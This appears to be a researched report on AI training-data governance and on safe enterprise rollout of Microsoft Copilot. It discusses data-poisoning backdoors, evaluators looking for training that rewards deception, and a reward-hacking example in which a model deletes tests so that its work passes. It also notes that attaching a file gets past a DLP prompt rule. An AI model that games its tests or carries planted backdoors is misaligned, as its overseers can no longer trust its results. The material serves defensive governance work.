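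The EU AI Act requires public summaries of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated the day before the model reached the EU market. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, the highest band on the form, and more than a billion images. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, and it does not specify which of the archive's many releases OpenAI used. The Commission's template calls for the top 10 per cent of scraped domains, but OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services, without naming any domains. OpenAI describes its quality and safety filters only in general terms and gives no results for them.

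The summary does tell a buyer where some of GPT-6 Astra's training data came from. OpenAI trained the model on conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, so people outside OpenAI can contribute training text by chatting. OpenAI also used synthetic data written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and by some specialised models from other companies. A fault in one of those models could therefore reach GPT-6 Astra through text that looks harmless. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a habit of answering in German passed from one copy of a model to another through lists of numbers. The summary doesn't let a buyer check whether GPT-6 Astra has picked up a fault in this way.

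Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that its web crawler respects paywalls and, where appropriate, site owners' instructions. These practices address copyright and access, but they do not exclude poisoned pages that are open to crawlers.

A supplier's attestation works best for facts that the supplier knows. OpenAI, for example, knows whether it trained on customers' conversations, and a false statement could expose it to fines or lawsuits. But neither the supplier nor the buyer knows whether a web-scale corpus contains a backdoor, so an honest attestation can cover only what the supplier did to look for one. The agencies therefore want buyers to review a developer's claims about its filtering before they accept a model. A buyer could ask what share of planted test documents the filter caught, and on what kind of text. It could also require the supplier by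 contract to report any compromised data it discovers later, which is probably more useful than a certificate that isn't updated.

Outside inspection is a possible middle course. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see training and evaluation data, source code and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine several claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.

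Buyers will learn only a limited amount from this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose that. Zvi welcomes the assessments but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. The assessments also address a different danger, training that rewards deception, and even a thorough search for it could miss 250 web pages planted by a stranger.

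### What release depends on at the largest developers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model, runs to almost 200 pages but describes data cleaning only briefly. Anthropic used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" and conducts due diligence on its training data. The case for release is about the model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's risk assessment begins with tests of what the model can do, which it compares with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It concluded that Opus 5 might help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It applied the matching safeguards, including classifiers that monitor the model's use in real time and security against theft of its parameters.

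The card's alignment assessment also has a section headed "Training data review", alongside reports from trial users and automated audits of the model's behaviour. This placement suggests that Anthropic treats the review as evidence about how the model will act.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach. But that standard lets each organisation set its own data-quality requirements.

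Release at both companies therefore depends mainly on capability and safeguard tests, and filtering is part of how they make the model. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a developer can measure a finished model's knowledge of biology directly, whatever the filter removed. Anthropic's filtering experiment also showed that a filter with better scores can produce a model that knows slightly more. The argument does not apply to backdoors, which capability tests tend to miss.

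OpenAI has since proposed an earlier check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 after the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI and calls them an "aspirational north star".

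As part of its proposal, OpenAI wants AI agents and people to review and clean reinforcement-learning datasets to avoid rewarding models for cheating, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Suppose a coding task gives full marks whenever the tests pass, and the model finds that it can delete the tests. The model then learns to cheat, even though nobody has attacked the data and every hash matches. Reviewers can fix such a task before training if they notice the loophole.

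The proposal has some parts of a data gate, since it uses a review of the dataset to decide whether training continues. The Indian Express mentions blocking thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested, but reports none for the dataset review, so it is unclear how many flawed tasks would stop a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment.

By 18 November, OpenAI had gone somewhat further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also says frontier training should run without live internet access. The rule is meant to contain the model, but it also affects the training data, because a model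 that browses the live web during training may learn from pages that nobody could have put on an approved list.

### When bad data turn up after training

A developer that discovers a poisoned file in an old dataset first has to find out which models the file affected. If the developer kept the signed lists, it can search them for the file's hash and find every model that loaded the file directly. It then adds any models fine-tuned from those, and any trained on text those models generated. It repeats the search until it finds no new models. The SciPy speakers had this use in mind and hoped to identify the affected models before anyone deployed them. Without such records, the developer may not be able to rule out any model trained after the file arrived.

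Retraining on clean data is the surest remedy, and how much training must be repeated depends on when the bad file was loaded. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and can resume from one saved before the poisoned data was loaded. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a run, the first comes on average about 0.4 per cent of the way through (1/251 of the data), so almost the whole run has to be repeated. A bad file in the last stage of post-training requires much less retraining. The company with the helpdesk model could return to the open-weight model it downloaded, remove the file and repeat its own training, which might take a few hours.

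Corrective training may be a cheaper alternative, and it is more likely to work if the developer has found the poisoned documents. The developer may be able to use them to work out the trigger and the intended behaviour, then train against them and test the result. But it can't be sure that it has found every poisoned document, or that the attacker planted only one behaviour.

In the meantime, the developer can restrict the model. If the poison was meant to make an agent run a command, removing the agent's access to commands limits the damage even if no one has found the trigger. Filtering out a known trigger phrase is weaker because a slightly different phrase might also work.

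If the possible harm is serious and no restriction reliably prevents it, the developer should withdraw the model. A company that rents out access can do this within minutes, though its customers will need an older version to use instead. A developer that has published the parameters cannot recall the copies, and their signatures will remain valid because verification shows only that the files are authentic. Anyone who uses a downloaded model therefore needs to check a current list of withdrawn versions as well as the signature.

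## How retrieval and input checks are built into a release

A model can pass every check on its training data and still show an employee a colleague's salary once a company connects it to internal files. Suppose the company uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft publishes its deployment procedure and announces changes to the controls, so outsiders can see in some detail how the checks work and what they miss.

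Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, writes that organisations were unprepared when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, with years of accumulated debris and "an unmanaged jungle" of permissions. Administrators now have much better tools, and more people depend on them, since Microsoft reports over 30 million paid licences.

### Seven steps to a wide release

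Microsoft's guide covers most of the work in the table, but it sets few pass criteria and doesn't specify who may delay a launch. The owners and stop conditions are therefore illustrative.

| Step | Owner | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every source the assistant can search | IT administrators | A source is missing from the list or has no named owner |
| 2. Classify the files | Site owners, with spot checks by the security team | A spot check finds more wrong labels than the agreed limit |
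| 3. Repair permissions | Site owners | A confidential file is still open to the whole company |
| 4. Exclude unresolved sites | IT administrators | An excluded site still turns up in answers |
| 5. Test with accounts of different rank | Testers who did not set the permissions | Any account receives text it should not |
| 6. Release to a small group | Head of security | A user receives text they should not, until someone finds and fixes the cause |
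| 7. Widen by department | Head of security | The department's own sites and accounts have not passed steps 1 to 5 |

If a site fails one of the first three steps, the administrators can exclude it in step 4 instead of delaying the whole release.

Besides shared sites, the inventory has to cover employees' personal OneDrive storage, emails, chats and calendars, and any outside service the company has connected. Microsoft directs administrators to reports that identify overshared, inactive and ownerless sites. If a site has no owner, nobody can say who needs its files. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that looks for owners, contacts them, and can archive a site or make it read-only if they do not reply. Only archiving keeps Copilot away from the contents, because Copilot can still read files on a read-only site.

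Ke and Minasyan also list common causes of oversharing on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites. These include sites set to public, default sharing links that work for everyone, a built-in group called "everyone except external users", and broken inheritance. Inheritance is broken when a folder has its own permissions instead of the site's. Tightening the site's permissions then doesn't restrict the folder, so the review has to check individual folders and files. Administrators can also disable overshared links in bulk with a tool that Microsoft added to its risk assessments. This is quicker than asking each owner, but it may lock out people who need the files.

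The company can repair permissions before it excludes anything because nobody is using its assistant yet. Microsoft's guide is also for organisations that have already switched Copilot on, and it starts with temporary exclusions. Administrators then check that Copilot no longer brings up the restricted material, repair the permissions and lift the exclusions.

For step 5, the company might set up accounts for a new clerk, a department manager, a personnel officer and a contractor. The testers plant a harmless file containing a made-up phrase in each restricted site, then ask for the phrase from every account. The clerk should get nothing, but the personnel officer should get the answer from the personnel site, because otherwise a broken search system that returned nothing to anyone could pass the test. The testers should also ask what a curious employee would ask, such as how much the directors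 earn.

A new test account can't fully test Copilot's search restrictions, because some of them make an exception for files a person has already used, and a new account has no history. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) recommends starting with a few licences, on the grounds that only real user activity can validate the other steps.

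Microsoft marks the pilot phase as optional in its deployment blueprint. *Episode 1* of a Microsoft series on oversharing (Stout, 2025) allows two to four days for a pilot, two to four weeks for deployment, and a month or more for the operating phase. *Episode 2* (Stout, 2025) gives the same durations for customers whose licences automate more of the work.

A pilot of a few days can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Suppose 50 people each ask 10 questions a day for four days, and none of the 2,000 answers leaks anything. If the questions are typical, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the leak rate is about 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent. Ten thousand employees asking at the same pace would ask 100,000 questions a day, and a leak rate of 0.15 per cent would mean 150 leaking answers a day. The pilot group should also include junior staff. Senior managers may have good reason to read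 most of the files, so a wrongly shared file is less likely to count as a leak when they see it.

### A worked example

The company still has to decide what to do with files that nobody has had time to review. All the figures in this example are invented. Of the company's 2 million files, 60,000 have links that work for anyone in the company, and 3,000 of those are sensitive, but the company doesn't know which ones.

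It could run a classifier over the 60,000 files and withhold those that it flags. If the classifier finds 90 per cent of the sensitive files, it misses

0.10 × 3,000 = 300

and the assistant can show those 300 to anyone who asks a matching question. Suppose the classifier also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless files, or 1,140. Alternatively, the company could withhold all 60,000 files, which would protect every sensitive file in the group but also withhold 57,000 harmless ones.

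| Choice | Sensitive files exposed | Harmless files withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold nothing | 3,000 | 0 |
| Withhold what the classifier flags | 300 | 1,140 |
| Withhold all 60,000 | 0 | 57,000 |

Compared with using the classifier, withholding everything protects another 300 sensitive files but makes another 55,860 harmless ones unavailable, about 186 for each extra sensitive file protected. These harmless files are less than 3 per cent of the collection, but they may be among the most useful, because people often create company-wide links for things everybody needs, such as the travel policy and the staff handbook.

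The company can release a withheld file later but can't undo a leak, which is a reason to withhold all 60,000 files at first and release each one after someone checks it. Reading them all would take 500 hours at 30 seconds each, but reviewers could restore much of the value early by starting with the files employees use most.

If the company relies on the classifier instead, it should sample the files that the classifier passed. There are 56,160 of them, and about 0.53 per cent are sensitive. A random sample of 560 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one sensitive file, and takes less than five hours to read. The company should decide beforehand how many sensitive files in the sample would stop the release.

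In practice, Copilot's main exclusion setting works on whole sites, so withholding 60,000 scattered files could also remove many others on the same sites. Some of the other 1.94 million files may also be sensitive and open to too many people through a public site or a large group, even without a company-wide link.

### Filtering by permission

A retrieval system can apply an employee's permissions before or after it searches, as long as it does so before the model receives any passages. It can search only the passages the employee may open, or it can take the best matches from the whole collection and then discard the forbidden ones.

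Filtering after the search can leave the model with nothing to work from. Suppose the software retrieves five passages, and the employee may open 20 per cent of the passages that match the question. If permission has nothing to do with rank, the chance that the filter discards all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

About a third of such questions would return no passages, even if the sixth-ranked passage is one the employee is allowed to read. The software can retrieve more passages at first, but this takes longer.

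Filtering before the search avoids the problem but usually requires a copy of each file's permissions in the index. If the system updates that copy once a day, an employee who loses access in the morning could still receive text from the file in the afternoon. The release test should therefore include removing someone's access to a file and measuring how long the assistant continues to give them text from it.

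Copilot runs every prompt with the permissions of the person who enters it, so filtering doesn't correct oversharing. Microsoft has therefore added three controls for SharePoint sites.

| Control | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits company-wide search and Copilot to an approved list of sites | The list holds at most 100 sites, and users can still find files they own or have used |
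| Restricted Content Discovery | Keeps chosen sites out of company-wide search and Copilot | Permissions stay as they are, and it does not cover OneDrive |
| Restricted Access Control | Allows only a named group to open a site, even if a folder has wider permissions | Everyone outside the group loses access to the files themselves |

An approved list suits a company that has checked only some of its sites, because a site that nobody has examined stays out by default. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the example of a marketing specialist who asks Copilot about budgets and gets an answer from a little-known budgeting site whose owner never set up proper permissions. After the administrator turns on an approved list without that site, the same question returns nothing from it. However, a colleague who had recently opened the budget files could still find them, because the restriction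 exempts files that a person has used, files that colleagues have shared directly and files from frequently visited sites, up to a limit of 2,000 items.

A hub site, which ties related sites together, counts as one entry toward the 100-site limit, but approving it also admits its associated sites. If the company approves a personnel hub with eight associated sites, it has admitted nine sites and needs to check the permissions on all of them.

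With Restricted Content Discovery, the company instead lists the sites to keep out, so it has to know which ones are risky. Microsoft warns in *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* that the setting may need more than a week to take full effect on a site with over 500,000 items, so a test the next day could fail even though the setting is right. Microsoft also cautions that overuse makes answers inaccurate or incomplete.

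Microsoft closed one gap in this control in 2026. Before then, users could still find files from an excluded site if they had recently viewed, edited or shared them. In a July notice, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was ending this exception and removing Copilot buttons from excluded sites. Employees with access can still open the files directly.

Another change makes it easier to lift an exclusion. According to Microsoft's *Site admin control for restricted content discovery* (2026), a company can let site administrators switch the restriction on and off if they record a justification. These administrators often know the content best, but they may also have shared it too widely. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros advises coaching them to ask before they lift the restriction. A strict gate would require someone else to approve the request.

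An older method leaves a site out of the search index. As Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Stopping Copilot Access to SharePoint Online Sites and Document Libraries* (2024) explains, Copilot can't use content that its queries can't find. But employees can't search within the site either. Restricted Content Discovery leaves the content in the index, so legal searches and automatic labelling still work.

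### Sensitivity labels and DLP rules

Site controls don't protect a file after someone copies it to another site. A sensitivity label stays with the file, and when Copilot uses a labelled document, it applies the same label to what it writes.

Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI* describes how the company labels its own files. Employees who create a shared site must choose a label for it, and Microsoft deletes sites that have none. Only the owner and members can open a new site until the owner unlocks it. New files without a label take the site's label. Every six months, the owner must confirm that the site is still needed and complies with the rules. Microsoft advises other companies to choose defaults carefully because employees usually keep them.

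A default label can be too loose or too strict. If a manager saves a redundancy plan on a site labelled "general", the plan gets the same label, and a rule that checks for confidential files will miss it. If the default is "confidential" everywhere, a rule that blocks confidential files leaves Copilot with little to read.

DLP rules act on labels and on what users type. Microsoft documents two conditions for Copilot, which administrators have to put in separate rules.

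| What the rule detects | What Copilot does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen label on a file or email | Leaves the content out of its answer | Calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, and files with no label or the wrong one |
| Sensitive data in a typed prompt, such as a passport number | Refuses to answer, or answers without searching the web | Data in a file uploaded with the prompt, and secrets with no recognisable pattern |

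The prompt rule detects a card number by its format. It would probably not detect "we are closing the Leeds office in March" unless the company had defined a pattern for it. An employee could also bypass the rule accidentally by attaching a spreadsheet of card numbers and typing only "summarise this".

A blocked file can still appear among an answer's citations. Copilot lists it only for people who have permission to open it, but someone given that permission by mistake may learn too much from the title alone, such as "Restructuring plan". The company should therefore check citations as well as the text of the answers in its account tests.

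In July 2026 Microsoft also introduced one standard message for cases where a DLP rule restricts content, so that users understand they are seeing a policy and not a fault (Microsoft, 2026). The message also helps testers tell a block from a search that found nothing. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that organisations can now link the message to their own page, where they could explain how to request access or get a wrong label corrected.

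The label rule originally covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) describes its extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, including an employee's own computer, with a rollout from mid-April. Microsoft announced the change in February, amid controversy over the fault that let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026). Wider coverage doesn't guarantee that the software enforces the rule, so the company using Copilot still has to test it in each location.

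DLP software can also run a rule in simulation mode, which records what the rule would have blocked but doesn't block it. Microsoft supplies a default rule for sensitive prompts that starts in this mode, and Stout recommends simulation for the pilot and enforcement for the wider deployment. Simulation shows how many harmless files and prompts a rule would catch. However, if a company forgets to switch to enforcement, leaks will be logged but not stopped, so the gate should check which mode each rule is in. Changes to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, and testers have to allow for that delay.

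Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a rule that prevents Copilot from using mail from external or untrusted domains. It would probably have blocked EchoLeak, but it also stops Copilot from summarising messages from customers. The rule is off by default. Microsoft planned a preview for June 2026 and has postponed general availability from late July 2026 to late January 2027. A company that needs Copilot to read external mail has to rely on designs that limit what the assistant can do with untrusted content.

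### Approving connectors

A connector gives Copilot access to a service outside the company's own Microsoft 365 files. Some connectors copy the service's content into Microsoft's index. For these, an administrator either keeps the permissions of the original system or makes everything visible to the whole company. Microsoft warns that the wrong choice can lead to oversharing. To change this setting later, administrators have to delete the connection and create it again, so it is best to check it before anyone uses the connector.

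Federated connectors query the outside service live, under the user's identity, and store no copy in Microsoft's services. Microsoft's *Introducing Federated Copilot Connectors* (2026) lists Canva, HubSpot, Notion and Google Calendar among the first. A company using these connectors has no index of the content to inspect before release, but it can check who has access to the service, what the contract allows and what the connector returns to test accounts. Topedia's *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default* (2026) notes that data from these connectors falls outside Microsoft's data protection addendum, which makes the contract with the outside service more important.

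Data can also leave the company through a connector. Microsoft's notice states that customers who use connectors authorise Microsoft to send customer data and personal data to third-party services. If an employee asks about a planned takeover and Copilot passes the target company's name to a financial-data service, the query could reveal the plan, and a review that covers only the data that comes back would miss this.

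Microsoft enabled the federated connectors by default in April 2026, after a seven-day window in which only administrators could see them. If administrators did nothing, the connectors became available to users, whereas a data gate would keep each connector off until somebody approved it. Topedia's author prefers to disable such features first and then enable them for a group or pilot. Microsoft supports this by providing a command that turns off all the connectors and by allowing a staged rollout to chosen groups.

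That command is no longer in use. According to Microsoft's *Manage Copilot connectors (Global setting) from Agent 365*, connectors follow a general setting called "Allowed agent types" from 5 October 2026. A company that had blocked connectors with the old command needs to confirm that the new setting also blocks them.

### Changes that require a new check

The company doesn't have to repeat all seven steps after every change. It needs to repeat the checks whose results the change could alter.

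| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New source | Classification, permissions and account tests for that source |
| New connector | Its permission setting, the contract, outgoing data and account tests |
| New user group | Account tests with that group's permissions |
| New model | Tests with planted instructions, and questions with known answers |
| Drifted permissions | The permission report, repairs, and account tests on the affected sites |

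An assistant can be given access to data that a company already holds. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a setting that controls whether Copilot can reach business data in Dataverse, a data store used by an organization's business applications. An administrator who turns it on gives Copilot access to more data without moving or sharing any files.

Acceptable permissions can become unacceptable when new users are added. For example, if the company gives 200 contractors ordinary staff accounts, they can open everything shared with "everyone except external users", although the owners may have meant to share it only with employees.

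Changing the model should not affect a permission filter that runs in separate software. But the new model might follow a planted instruction that the old one ignored, or misstate a policy that the old one reported correctly. Tests for these failures should run on the same regular schedule as the tests for changes in Copilot's code.

Permissions change gradually, so no single event prompts a review. Suppose, again with invented figures, that employees create company-wide links to 50 sensitive files a month. With a review every six months, as for Microsoft's own sites, 300 such files would accumulate between reviews, as many as the classifier missed in the earlier example. If employees create the links at a steady rate, the links would stay open for an average of three months. A weekly report of new company-wide links to labelled files would shorten this to a few days. Microsoft also recommends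 turning off or restricting the broadest kinds of sharing link across the organisation, which should prevent some of these errors.

The assistant is already in use when a new check fails, and the company can usually remove the affected site, connector or user group without shutting down the rest.

### The dispute over delay

Critics object that organisations can spend years preparing data and never release anything. Oliver Wise, a former chief data officer at the US Department of Commerce, says in FedTech that some of his peers mistakenly think they need a comprehensive data inventory before they start on AI, and that this belief can paralyse an agency. He would rather start with a pressing problem, prepare the data needed to solve it, and build the inventory along the way.

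A related objection is that delaying a release can make leaks more likely. An employee who can't get a summary from the company's assistant may paste the same confidential report into a public chatbot, where the company's permissions no longer apply.

Neither objection rests on a measurement. Wise draws on experience and gives no figures for how often inventories delay projects or what the delays cost. CoreView's survey suggests that security concerns often delay Copilot, but it doesn't show whether those delays prevented leaks or drove employees to other tools. IBM's studies of breached organisations are weak evidence against the second objection, since incidents with unapproved tools became more common while strict approval processes became rarer. The general spread of AI could explain that pattern, so the studies don't settle whether approval processes push people towards unapproved tools.

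The case for preparing first also relies largely on practitioners' opinions. In TechTarget's *Data and AI governance must team up for AI to succeed*, the consultant Theresa Ancick says models built on poorly governed data produce inaccurate results in testing and can't go into production. If she is right, skipping preparation saves no time. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros argues that users who have seen a leak through Copilot will be slow to trust AI tools again. Neither source compares organisations that prepared first with those that didn't.

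Limiting the release by scope would address much of Wise's objection. The company could start with questions about travel, expenses and computer problems, which might need only 20 sites. It would inventory and check those sites fully, and leave the others out until it had a reason to add them. This is close to what Wise recommends, but it depends on using an approved list. With a list of exclusions, an incomplete inventory is dangerous because the assistant can search every site nobody has examined. Microsoft says Restricted SharePoint Search is meant to help customers "maintain momentum" while they put fuller protection in place.

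Shannon Fuller, who leads data governance at the supermarket company Ahold Delhaize USA, describes a similar arrangement for AI development in the TechTarget article. His team lets data scientists experiment freely within a controlled environment. When a model shows promise, the team makes sure the data have suitable security and privacy controls before development continues. Sometimes the team answers "not right now" and helps the developers find another way to reach their goal.

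Microsoft 365 for IT Pros warns that a narrow release can go too far, because giving Copilot too little access removes much of its value. An employee whose question falls outside the approved sites may also turn to a public chatbot. The company can reduce that risk by logging the questions the assistant could not answer and next checking the sites that would answer the most common ones. It can also encrypt its most sensitive files. Erica Toelle of Microsoft explained on the company's forum in February 2026 that a label doesn't stop someone from uploading a file to another AI tool, but a label with encryption prevents the tool from reading it.

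The company could use its own rollout to find out whether waiting drives people to unapproved tools. It would have to randomly choose which departments receive the assistant first, then compare their use of public chatbots with that of the departments still waiting. If it also counted sensitive uploads to public chatbots and leaks through the assistant, it could see whether the delay prevented more harm than it caused.
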